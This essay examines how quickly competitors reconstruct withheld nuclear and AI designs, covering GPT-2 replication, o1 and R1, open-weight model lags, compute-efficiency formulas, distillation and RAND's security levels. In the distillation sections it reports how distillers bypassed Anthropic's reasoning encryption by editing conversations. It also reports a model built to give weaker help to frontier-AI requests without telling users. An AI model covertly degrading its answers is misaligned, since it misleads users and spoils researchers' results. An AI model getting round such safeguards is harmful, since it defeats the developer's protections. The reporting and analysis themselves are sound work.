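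The experiment left out the most expensive part of getting a bomb. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that they could have any material in any shape, so they didn't have to obtain plutonium or build the device. A typical estimate at the time for a plutonium plant was $60 million, and running it would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Three physicists cost very little by comparison. Secrecy about the basic design was therefore probably a small obstacle by the mid-1960s for any country that could afford the plant.

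The result is weaker evidence of how quickly a rival could have reconstructed the design in 1945. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. One of their sources was a 1960 report written to warn people about the spread of nuclear weapons.

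### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to classified documents, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. A magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print his article, but the American government persuaded a federal judge to block it in March 1979. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing similar information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

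The government's lawsuit more or less confirmed that Morland was right, which most readers could not have checked. It also drew far more attention to the article than a small political magazine could have.

However, Morland had recovered only a principle, which is far from a working design. The Livermore physicists had also looked at hydrogen bombs towards the end of their experiment, and saw no way to design a credible one without a nuclear test. Morland's case shows that a determined outsider could find the central idea 27 years after the first hydrogen bomb exploded, but it doesn't show that he could have found it after two years.

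### Rebuilding GPT-2

A competitor can test a reconstructed AI model much faster than this, by running it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper and released the smallest version, but withheld the weights of the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages until November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of those nine months.

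By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One team that went on to publish its version included two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they took the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. Like OpenAI, they collected training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI hadn't said exactly how it cleaned its data, and the team couldn't reach the researchers, so they wrote their own cleaning rules.

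The training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The resulting model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets the team tried, measured by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. So the undisclosed details of data cleaning apparently didn't matter much. Much of the difficulty in such projects was mundane. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt that year, describes out-of-date or missing documentation for Google's AI chips, which led to problems that had to be solved by trial and error.

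GPT-2 was easy to reconstruct because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions of it. Outsiders had most of the design and mainly needed to replace the missing weights. A model whose developer published nothing would be harder to reconstruct. But GPT-2 does show that withholding weights alone delays others only a little once the design is public and the compute is affordable.

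It also shows how much depended on restraint by other groups. The AI company Hugging Face and the makers of Grover held back their own large models. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown team published its version, arguing that many others could do the same and that the model would help people detect machine-written text. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since one release was enough to make the weights public even though most of the groups kept theirs private. Secrecy between laboratories also made it harder to agree on withholding the models. OpenAI found it awkward even to discuss the matter with other organisations, because doing so meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it often wasn't clear whom to approach.

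Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid release strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the results anyway. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, others had already released larger ones.

The delay may still have been useful. OpenAI used it to study misuse and detection with outside partners, and found little sign of harm. The people it saw discussing misuse online seemed to understand little about machine learning and had no evident means of carrying out their plans. Most of those able to rebuild the model didn't want to abuse it, although OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. If a model could do serious damage, limiting it to a few careful groups for six months might be very valuable.

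### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and published its weights and a description of how it was made.

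Whether DeepSeek found the method for itself is disputed. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had used distillation on OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Its peer-reviewed paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall, as saying that he couldn't be completely sure no OpenAI examples had been used, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe was probably good enough without them.

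Other groups' attempts to use the training method DeepSeek published seem to be the most useful evidence available, because judging them doesn't require trusting either company. Distilling a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained it. If the published method works for others, then DeepSeek had a working method, whatever else went into its training data. Most likely, DeepSeek rediscovered the central technique, and any copying was a shortcut it could have done without. Sacks's claim could still be true of part of the process.

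The four months are only a rough measure of how long rediscovery takes. DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models before September, in which case it needed longer than four months. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released a product, so the secret lasted longer than the gap between releases. DeepSeek was also one of the few highly capable laboratories with a strong base model of its own.

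DeepSeek then published its method, which ended the secret for everyone else too. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer of the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all* that the company had "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. A rival that rediscovers a method and publishes it creates many new competitors for the original developer instead of one, and the developer can't control whether the first rival to rediscover it will publish.

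### What it is worth to know that something works

In each of these cases, the people reconstructing the design knew from the start that success was possible. The Livermore physicists listed this as an advantage, and it would matter even more in AI, because when a training run fails, researchers often can't tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a mistake. If they know somebody else has made the idea work, they look for the mistake. The German physicists who gave up on graphite might well have measured it again if they had heard the Americans were building a reactor with it.

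When OpenAI announced o1, it also told competitors which kind of training had produced the result and that spending more on that training would improve results further. The company could have sold the model and said less about why it worked.

Still, these cases can't show how much time a team saves by knowing that a problem has been solved, since none of them includes a comparable team that didn't know. To measure that, someone would have to give two equally good teams the same problem and tell only one of them that it had been solved. The knowledge also isn't enough by itself, since France and China tested their first bombs 15 and 19 years after Hiroshima.

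### Novices in a biology laboratory

The gap between having information and being able to use it is widest in work done by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI closes that gap. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters on dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials in a fully equipped laboratory and were taught nothing except safety.

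The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference this small.

About 94% of the participants failed, although both groups could look up almost anything published on the subject. Participants with AI asked for their materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, partly because the models often suggested the wrong ones. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading.

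The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

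The models also dated from mid-2025. Newer ones are much more capable, and people have had more practice using them, so the trial doesn't show the limit of what AI could do for a novice now. But the trial was also easier than a real project. Like the Livermore experiment, it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it treated the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry one project through from start to finish.

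### What AI researchers would change

None of the people who rebuilt a withheld design in these cases had an AI system doing the research for them, but their experience suggests which obstacles one would remove. The Livermore physicists spent much of their time searching the literature, deciding which calculations they needed and writing up results. Replicators of GPT-2 adapted someone else's code, rebuilt a dataset and struggled with bad documentation. AI systems can now do a large part of this work, but they can't supply the compute for a training run, and compute is what a weaker competitor is most likely to lack.

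If a competitor's researchers work twice as fast, a method that would have taken them four months to find might take a little over two, because some of the time goes on waiting for experiments to run. The original developer would also find new methods faster, so each secret might be worth less, but the developer would have more of them. Which effect is larger depends on whether the competitor has equally good AI systems. A laboratory with worse systems would rediscover methods more slowly, and secrecy would protect the leader for longer than the record of human researchers suggests.

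An AI laboratory could test this by repeating the Livermore experiment with agents in place of the physicists. It would choose a training technique that it had kept secret, give the agents all the public information and a fixed amount of compute, tell them that some improvement existed, and measure how long they took to find it. Having the agents reproduce a published paper would be easier, but it would measure how fast a leaked design spreads. The laboratory would also need to check whether the agents already had the answer. A model trained after a technique became public may have learned it from the training data, and a laboratory's own model may have learned a secret technique from the company's code.

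## How fast AI advances reach competitors

The four months between o1 and R1 are a single case, but several organisations have measured how far followers lag behind leaders across many models. Most compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so these measurements also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States.

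A lag measures how long a follower took to reach a given level of performance, but not how it got there. The follower may have caught up quickly without leaked secrets, or slowly because it lacked chips, so the length of the lag alone doesn't prove whether secrecy works.

### What the tests show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this score, its researchers compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier leading models. On average, they had to go back four months to find a day when the leading model was not clearly better. In their previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

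Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers decided whether a model was "clearly better" by recalculating the index many times from resampled test results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a lenient standard. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six. That two-month change is larger than the one-month difference between the two periods, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

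The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this second result weaker because it has only a few such simulations.

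AISI also warned that these lags don't predict how soon followers will match the unusually large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave an early indication in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models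 did so in about 20.

A follower can look much closer to the frontier on well-known tests than on less familiar ones. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data.

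*China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article in The Decoder, suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda and pointed to an independent index in which the gap had stayed roughly constant rather than widened. That is a fair objection to CAISI's trend, but it doesn't explain why the same model did so much worse on unpublished tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and had reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out errors in its set-up. CAISI was also less severe in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, where it found a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking.

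The most recent figures disagree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate of three to six months overall. It suggests that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months, but gives no source for that figure. By contrast, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A 3% gap and a lag of several months can both be right, because strong models get similar scores on a test that most of them nearly pass. For released models, a lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence, with shorter lags on public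 tests and longer ones on private tests.

Even then, the follower has only caught up with an older model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on another combined index, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had scored 60. The follower would have to gain nine more points to match it, while the leader improved further.

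The gap between laboratories may also be larger than the gap between their released products, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it immediately. Outsiders see a lag of three months, but the real lag is seven. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos was about as long as the leader's in this example, from February to June. A follower might hold back models too, and then the apparent lag could be longer than the real one. When both sides keep their capabilities secret, governments can't be sure how much time they have.

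### Catching up with less compute

Followers usually have fewer chips than leaders, partly because of American export controls. They can still catch up because the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

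As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But a developer with a large budget can use the same improvements to reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. So dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the biggest laboratories and then spread to others, while those laboratories stay ahead. Their lead shrinks only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain there. The same may apply to some kinds of harm, where an attacker needs only a certain level of ability and is no less dangerous because somebody else has more.

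A short calculation gives the time a follower needs. Suppose the leader trains a model with an amount of compute C, and the competitor has only a fraction f of that amount. Better algorithms divide the compute needed for the same result by g each year. After t years, the competitor needs C/gᵗ. It catches up when this equals the compute it has:

C / gᵗ = f × C, so gᵗ = 1/f, and t = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

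With a tenth of the compute (f = 0.1) and a threefold gain each year (g = 3), the competitor needs 2.303/1.099 years, or about 25 months. Other values give:

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

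The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. The factor of three is Aschenbrenner's estimate. Researchers have studied image classification in more detail and still disagree. According to Pilz and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for one standard result fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A competitor with a tenth of the compute would wait more than four years at the first rate and two and a half years at the second.

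The higher rates in the table are assumptions that show how quickly the wait shrinks, but they may be plausible for language models. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute behind many models, which allow a rough estimate of the rate. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 had in March 2023, with about a sixth of the compute, so efficiency rose by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. But the May 2025 version of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the compute, which would imply a factor of several thousand a year, too high to be a general rate. Comparing a single pair of models can mislead because the compute figures are estimates, the first developer may have trained its model inefficiently, and the second may have learned from other companies' models.

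The measured lags raise the same puzzle. If a competitor with a tenth of the compute is only eight months behind, the formula implies that algorithms improve about 32-fold a year. If it is four months behind, they improve 1,000-fold. A tenth is realistic, since Epoch AI's compute estimates for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and GPT-5 differ by about a factor of ten, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. So either algorithms have improved much faster than threefold a year, or competitors are further behind than tests suggest, or they have a shortcut that the formula leaves out. All three are probably true to some extent.

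The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- The two developers start with the same knowledge, and the competitor gets every later improvement as soon as it exists.
- The competitor's compute stays fixed. If it doubles each year while g is 3, the competitor advances as if g were 6, and the wait with a tenth of the compute falls from 25 months to 15.
- Improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, and there is enough training data.
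- Nobody steals or copies anything.

If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress for everyone, a factor of 3 a year would become a factor of 9, and the competitor's wait would halve to about 13 months.

### What a secret adds to the delay

Design secrecy breaks the assumption of equal knowledge. Pilz and colleagues expect large laboratories to develop better algorithms of their own and to widen their lead with them. Suppose the leader has hidden insights that make its training k times as efficient as the competitor's. The competitor then needs k times as much compute to begin with, and the formula becomes

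t = ln(k/f) / ln(g).

With k = 3, f = 0.1 and g = 3, the secret lengthens the wait from 25 months to 37. It adds exactly one year because it provides the same gain as one year of ordinary progress. If g is 60, the same secret adds only about three months. The faster the field advances, the less time each secret adds, so a leader has to keep finding new ones.

Aschenbrenner thought that a country could gain the equivalent of 10 to 100 times more compute by keeping its insights to itself. Between two countries with equal hardware, that advantage would last 25 to 50 months at the rate of progress he assumed, or 7 to 13 months if progress were 60-fold a year.

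Secrecy can also slow the competitor's later progress if laboratories stop publishing and it has to find each improvement alone. If its yearly gain fell from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, the competitor with a tenth of the compute would wait 40 months instead of 25, even if the leader had no hidden insights at the start. Over several years, this slowdown has a larger effect than a single secret. But one leader can't cause it alone, because the competitor can still learn from others who publish, such as DeepSeek.

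Most of these delays would be long enough for some safety work, and much longer than the lags in the tests. Distillation seems the most likely cause of the difference, because a competitor can do it without learning anything about the design.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions or tasks. The developer can also ask the stronger model to write practice tasks or to grade the weaker model's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

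In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking these rules. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

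Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, in some cases by tracing requests to particular employees. But it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that it believes distillation undermines. Outsiders can't check the attribution, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so Anthropic's figures are poor evidence that DeepSeek owed its success to Claude.

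In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation against six Chinese companies. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1.

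Some details of the accusation don't fit together. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection of data for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training. These problems are a reason to want the underlying evidence before accepting that distillation was the core of the strategy, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

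In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records for a report that The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. They published this in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview with its raw reasoning hidden. Reuters found that Chinese government policy encourages distillation for industry, but found no instruction to distil American models.

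Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published evidence fits their view better. It shows that distillation is common and useful, but nobody has published an experiment that separates its contribution from those of the other factors.

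### What distillation leaves behind

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing its design. A competitor can't work out the next improvement from the model's answers alone, so it may have to wait for the leader's next model and distil that too. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

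Reuters reports that distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for a lot of computing power. A competitor collects examples only of the skills it asks about, and only when the model answers. This may be why Kimi K3 did well in public rankings but badly at hacking, as The Decoder suggested. The American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so competitors have fewer good answers to copy. But a shortage of compute or less interest in hacking at Moonshot could also explain the results.

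Distillation can spread a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections against misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits during the government tests.

A competitor that copies an AI-built superintelligence through distillation has less need for its design if the copy can do research. The competitor might distil enough skill in AI research for its own model to rediscover the methods it couldn't copy. Whether this would work is unknown, because research takes long chains of decisions, and for many of them a user sees only the results.

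### Selling access without giving away the model

Developers sell access to their models because they need the income, part of which buys compute. In the formula with g = 3, a leader that doubles its compute relative to a competitor's adds about eight months to the competitor's wait. But others can use any answer the leader sells as training data. Neither keeping the design secret nor guarding the weights helps prevent this.

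Companies can make the answers less useful to copy, but doing so can raise costs for honest customers. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning so that customers can't collect it. Distillers found that they could get around this by editing earlier parts of a conversation, so when Anthropic detects such edits, it now withholds the affected reasoning from the model itself. Anthropic warns that the model may then produce significantly more text, which makes it more expensive to use.

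The American agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, which could affect the quality of the answers without the customer's knowledge. Anthropic had already tried something similar with Fable 5, which was meant to recognise requests about developing frontier models and give less effective help without telling the user. After the outcry described in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Like distillers, safety researchers send large numbers of similar questions to a model, so a company that secretly degrades its answers could spoil their results, and they would have no way of knowing.

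The strongest measure is to limit who can use a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, and OpenAI has restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra. The main concern with Mythos was hacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. AISI had examined the model by April 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding it from general release, so an outside body could assess the danger before most competitors could use the model.

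A restricted release gives defenders time to repair their software, and it delays distillation. But it doesn't stop competitors from learning that the capability exists, and the developer loses sales while it waits. It also works only until a competitor that won't restrict its own release catches up. If a competitor reaches the same level within four to eight months and publishes its weights, as several Chinese companies regularly do, nobody can withdraw them.

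A laboratory with an automated AI researcher could keep it entirely for its own use and earn money from weaker models. Competitors then couldn't distill the system, because they would have none of its answers to train on. But customers and independent researchers couldn't test it either, and the laboratory would still have to trust everyone with access to the weights, whether inside or outside the laboratory.

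## How well AI designs can be guarded against theft

Even if a laboratory lets nobody else use its best system, a thief could copy the weights, and an employee could tell an outsider the main ideas behind it. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a study of each problem. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes what protecting the weights would require. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends the same framework to algorithmic insights. Both studies rely on structured expert judgement about attackers and defences, not on tests of the defences in a real laboratory.

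### Attackers and security levels

The framework divides attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level. Level 3, for example, is a set of measures that would probably stop attackers in class 3.

| Class and level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person, several days | $1,000 |
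| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary work | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | The strongest states, for their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The budgets are upper limits. Insiders belong to class 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal group, even though insiders have far less money.

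The strongest states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but they reserve class 5 operations for a few targets. Nevo told AI Frontiers that a project needs level 5 only if it is critical to keep out a state's top-priority operations. If a superintelligence could decide a military competition, as Aschenbrenner assumed, rival states would have strong reason to make stealing its design a top priority.

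### How the experts reached their judgements

Twenty experts contributed to a workshop that RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing. They judged whether each class of attacker could use each route to an insight, and whether each set of measures would stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find sets of measures that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts, read about past cases and asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

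The resulting list has 44 routes by which an insight could leak, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones involve former employees, people who reveal something in conversation, three kinds of watching or listening, and training data that an attacker has altered to make a model reveal secrets later.

The experts thought even class 1 attackers could use some of the routes, because these depend on mistakes such as badly configured systems or carelessly stored passwords. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference.

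### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Weights are files, and most employees never need to copy them. A laboratory can keep them on a few well-defended servers, and the 2024 framework already rules out copies on laptops at level 2. An insight may exist at the same time in code, design documents, messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name six properties that a developer should consider when deciding how to protect one:

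- **Size and complexity.** One person can memorise a short idea but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more employees need the insight for their work, the more people can lose it.
- **Medium and location.** A document, a program and a memory each need different protection.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some techniques from how a product behaves, while others leave no visible trace.
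- **Transferability.** A technique that works on many kinds of model is worth more to a thief.
- **Shelf life.** An insight loses its value when the field moves on or a rival finds it independently.

The last two affect how much a thief gains rather than how hard the theft is. Valuable insights can be small and simple. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough that workshop participants thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowing what doesn't work is also valuable. A laboratory may spend months ruling out an approach, and a rival can save those months by hearing one sentence about it.

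Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight doesn't give a thief a working system, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Weights can also reveal some of the insights used to create them, so a developer can't protect its design without protecting its weights.

### Dividing up the secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization central to their framework. At level 2, it is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At level 4, the computers enforce the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read files in another. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

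Limiting how many people know a secret makes a leak less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only 50 people know it, the chance is 22% in one year and 63% over four years.

Suppose the design has five parts and a different group of 50 people knows each one. The chance that at least one part leaks within a year is 71%, but the chance that all five leak is only about 0.05%. Compartments therefore protect a complete recipe far better than a single idea, and a rival may lack only a single idea. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent. A state that set out to recruit someone in every group would have a much better than 0.05% chance of getting all five parts.

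### What the two highest levels demand

An ordinary company can reach Level 3, which includes screening new employees, monitoring staff for unusual behaviour and banning the use of personal devices for AI research. Defence contractors already work in a similar way. Higher levels require changes to how the whole organisation works.

At level 4, the most sensitive work happens on networks with no outside connection, in rooms shielded against eavesdropping. Employees can access particularly sensitive insights only when two people are present. They can work remotely only from approved places, must report certain relationships and face strict rules on foreign travel. The company reviews what they publish and makes them take holidays so that irregularities come to light while someone else does the job. It also needs independent checks on where its hardware came from.

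Level 5 keeps the most protected insights in completely isolated buildings. Staff can't work on them remotely, need government clearance or something equivalent, and may have to live on site. Separate compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, in case a foreign state has tampered with one of them. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a system has failed and the people who could repair it are in the wrong compartment.

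Nobody has measured how much strict security would slow AI research. It would probably hurt AI research more than many other secret projects, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. At the 90% speed that Aschenbrenner assumed, a developer would lose 1.2 months of progress a year relative to an equally capable rival working at full speed. At 70% speed it would lose 3.6 months a year, and a six-month lead would disappear in 20 months even if nothing leaked. Strict security helps preserve a lead only if theft would have reduced it by more than the slowdown does.

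Some of these measures probably require government help. A company can build a shielded room, but it can't give its staff government clearances. The buildings for level 5 also need specialised construction and official accreditation that can take years. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that investigators might not be able to complete one for many of the foreign researchers a project would want to hire.

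Security clearances don't reliably prevent theft by insiders. The National Security Agency (NSA) vetted its staff thoroughly, but Edward Snowden, a contractor, still took a huge number of its secrets in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that it then began to require two people's approval for high-risk tasks and to monitor everyone for unusual activity.

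Nevo thinks critics exaggerate the burden, because level 5 would apply only to the small groups that work directly with a frontier model's full weights. This argument is good for weights but weaker for insights, because the people who develop and apply a training method have to know it. The 2026 report, which Nevo also co-wrote, acknowledges that the conflict between security and productivity is likely to be more severe for insights.

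A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. This could suit a developer whose rivals will rediscover most of its insights within months, but much less so if it has an insight that they are unlikely to find for years.

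### What expert judgement can't establish

Neither study shows that any level would hold against a determined state, and the wording of the levels reflects this. Levels 1 to 4 describe systems that "can likely thwart" the matching class of attacker, but level 5 describes one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

The experts agreed most about the two lowest levels, which matter least for a superintelligence. At the higher levels, some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential. This disagreement can't be settled from public evidence, because intelligence agencies seldom reveal which methods succeeded. The group was also small and made up mostly of security specialists, with one person listed under AI research and one under AI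 safety.

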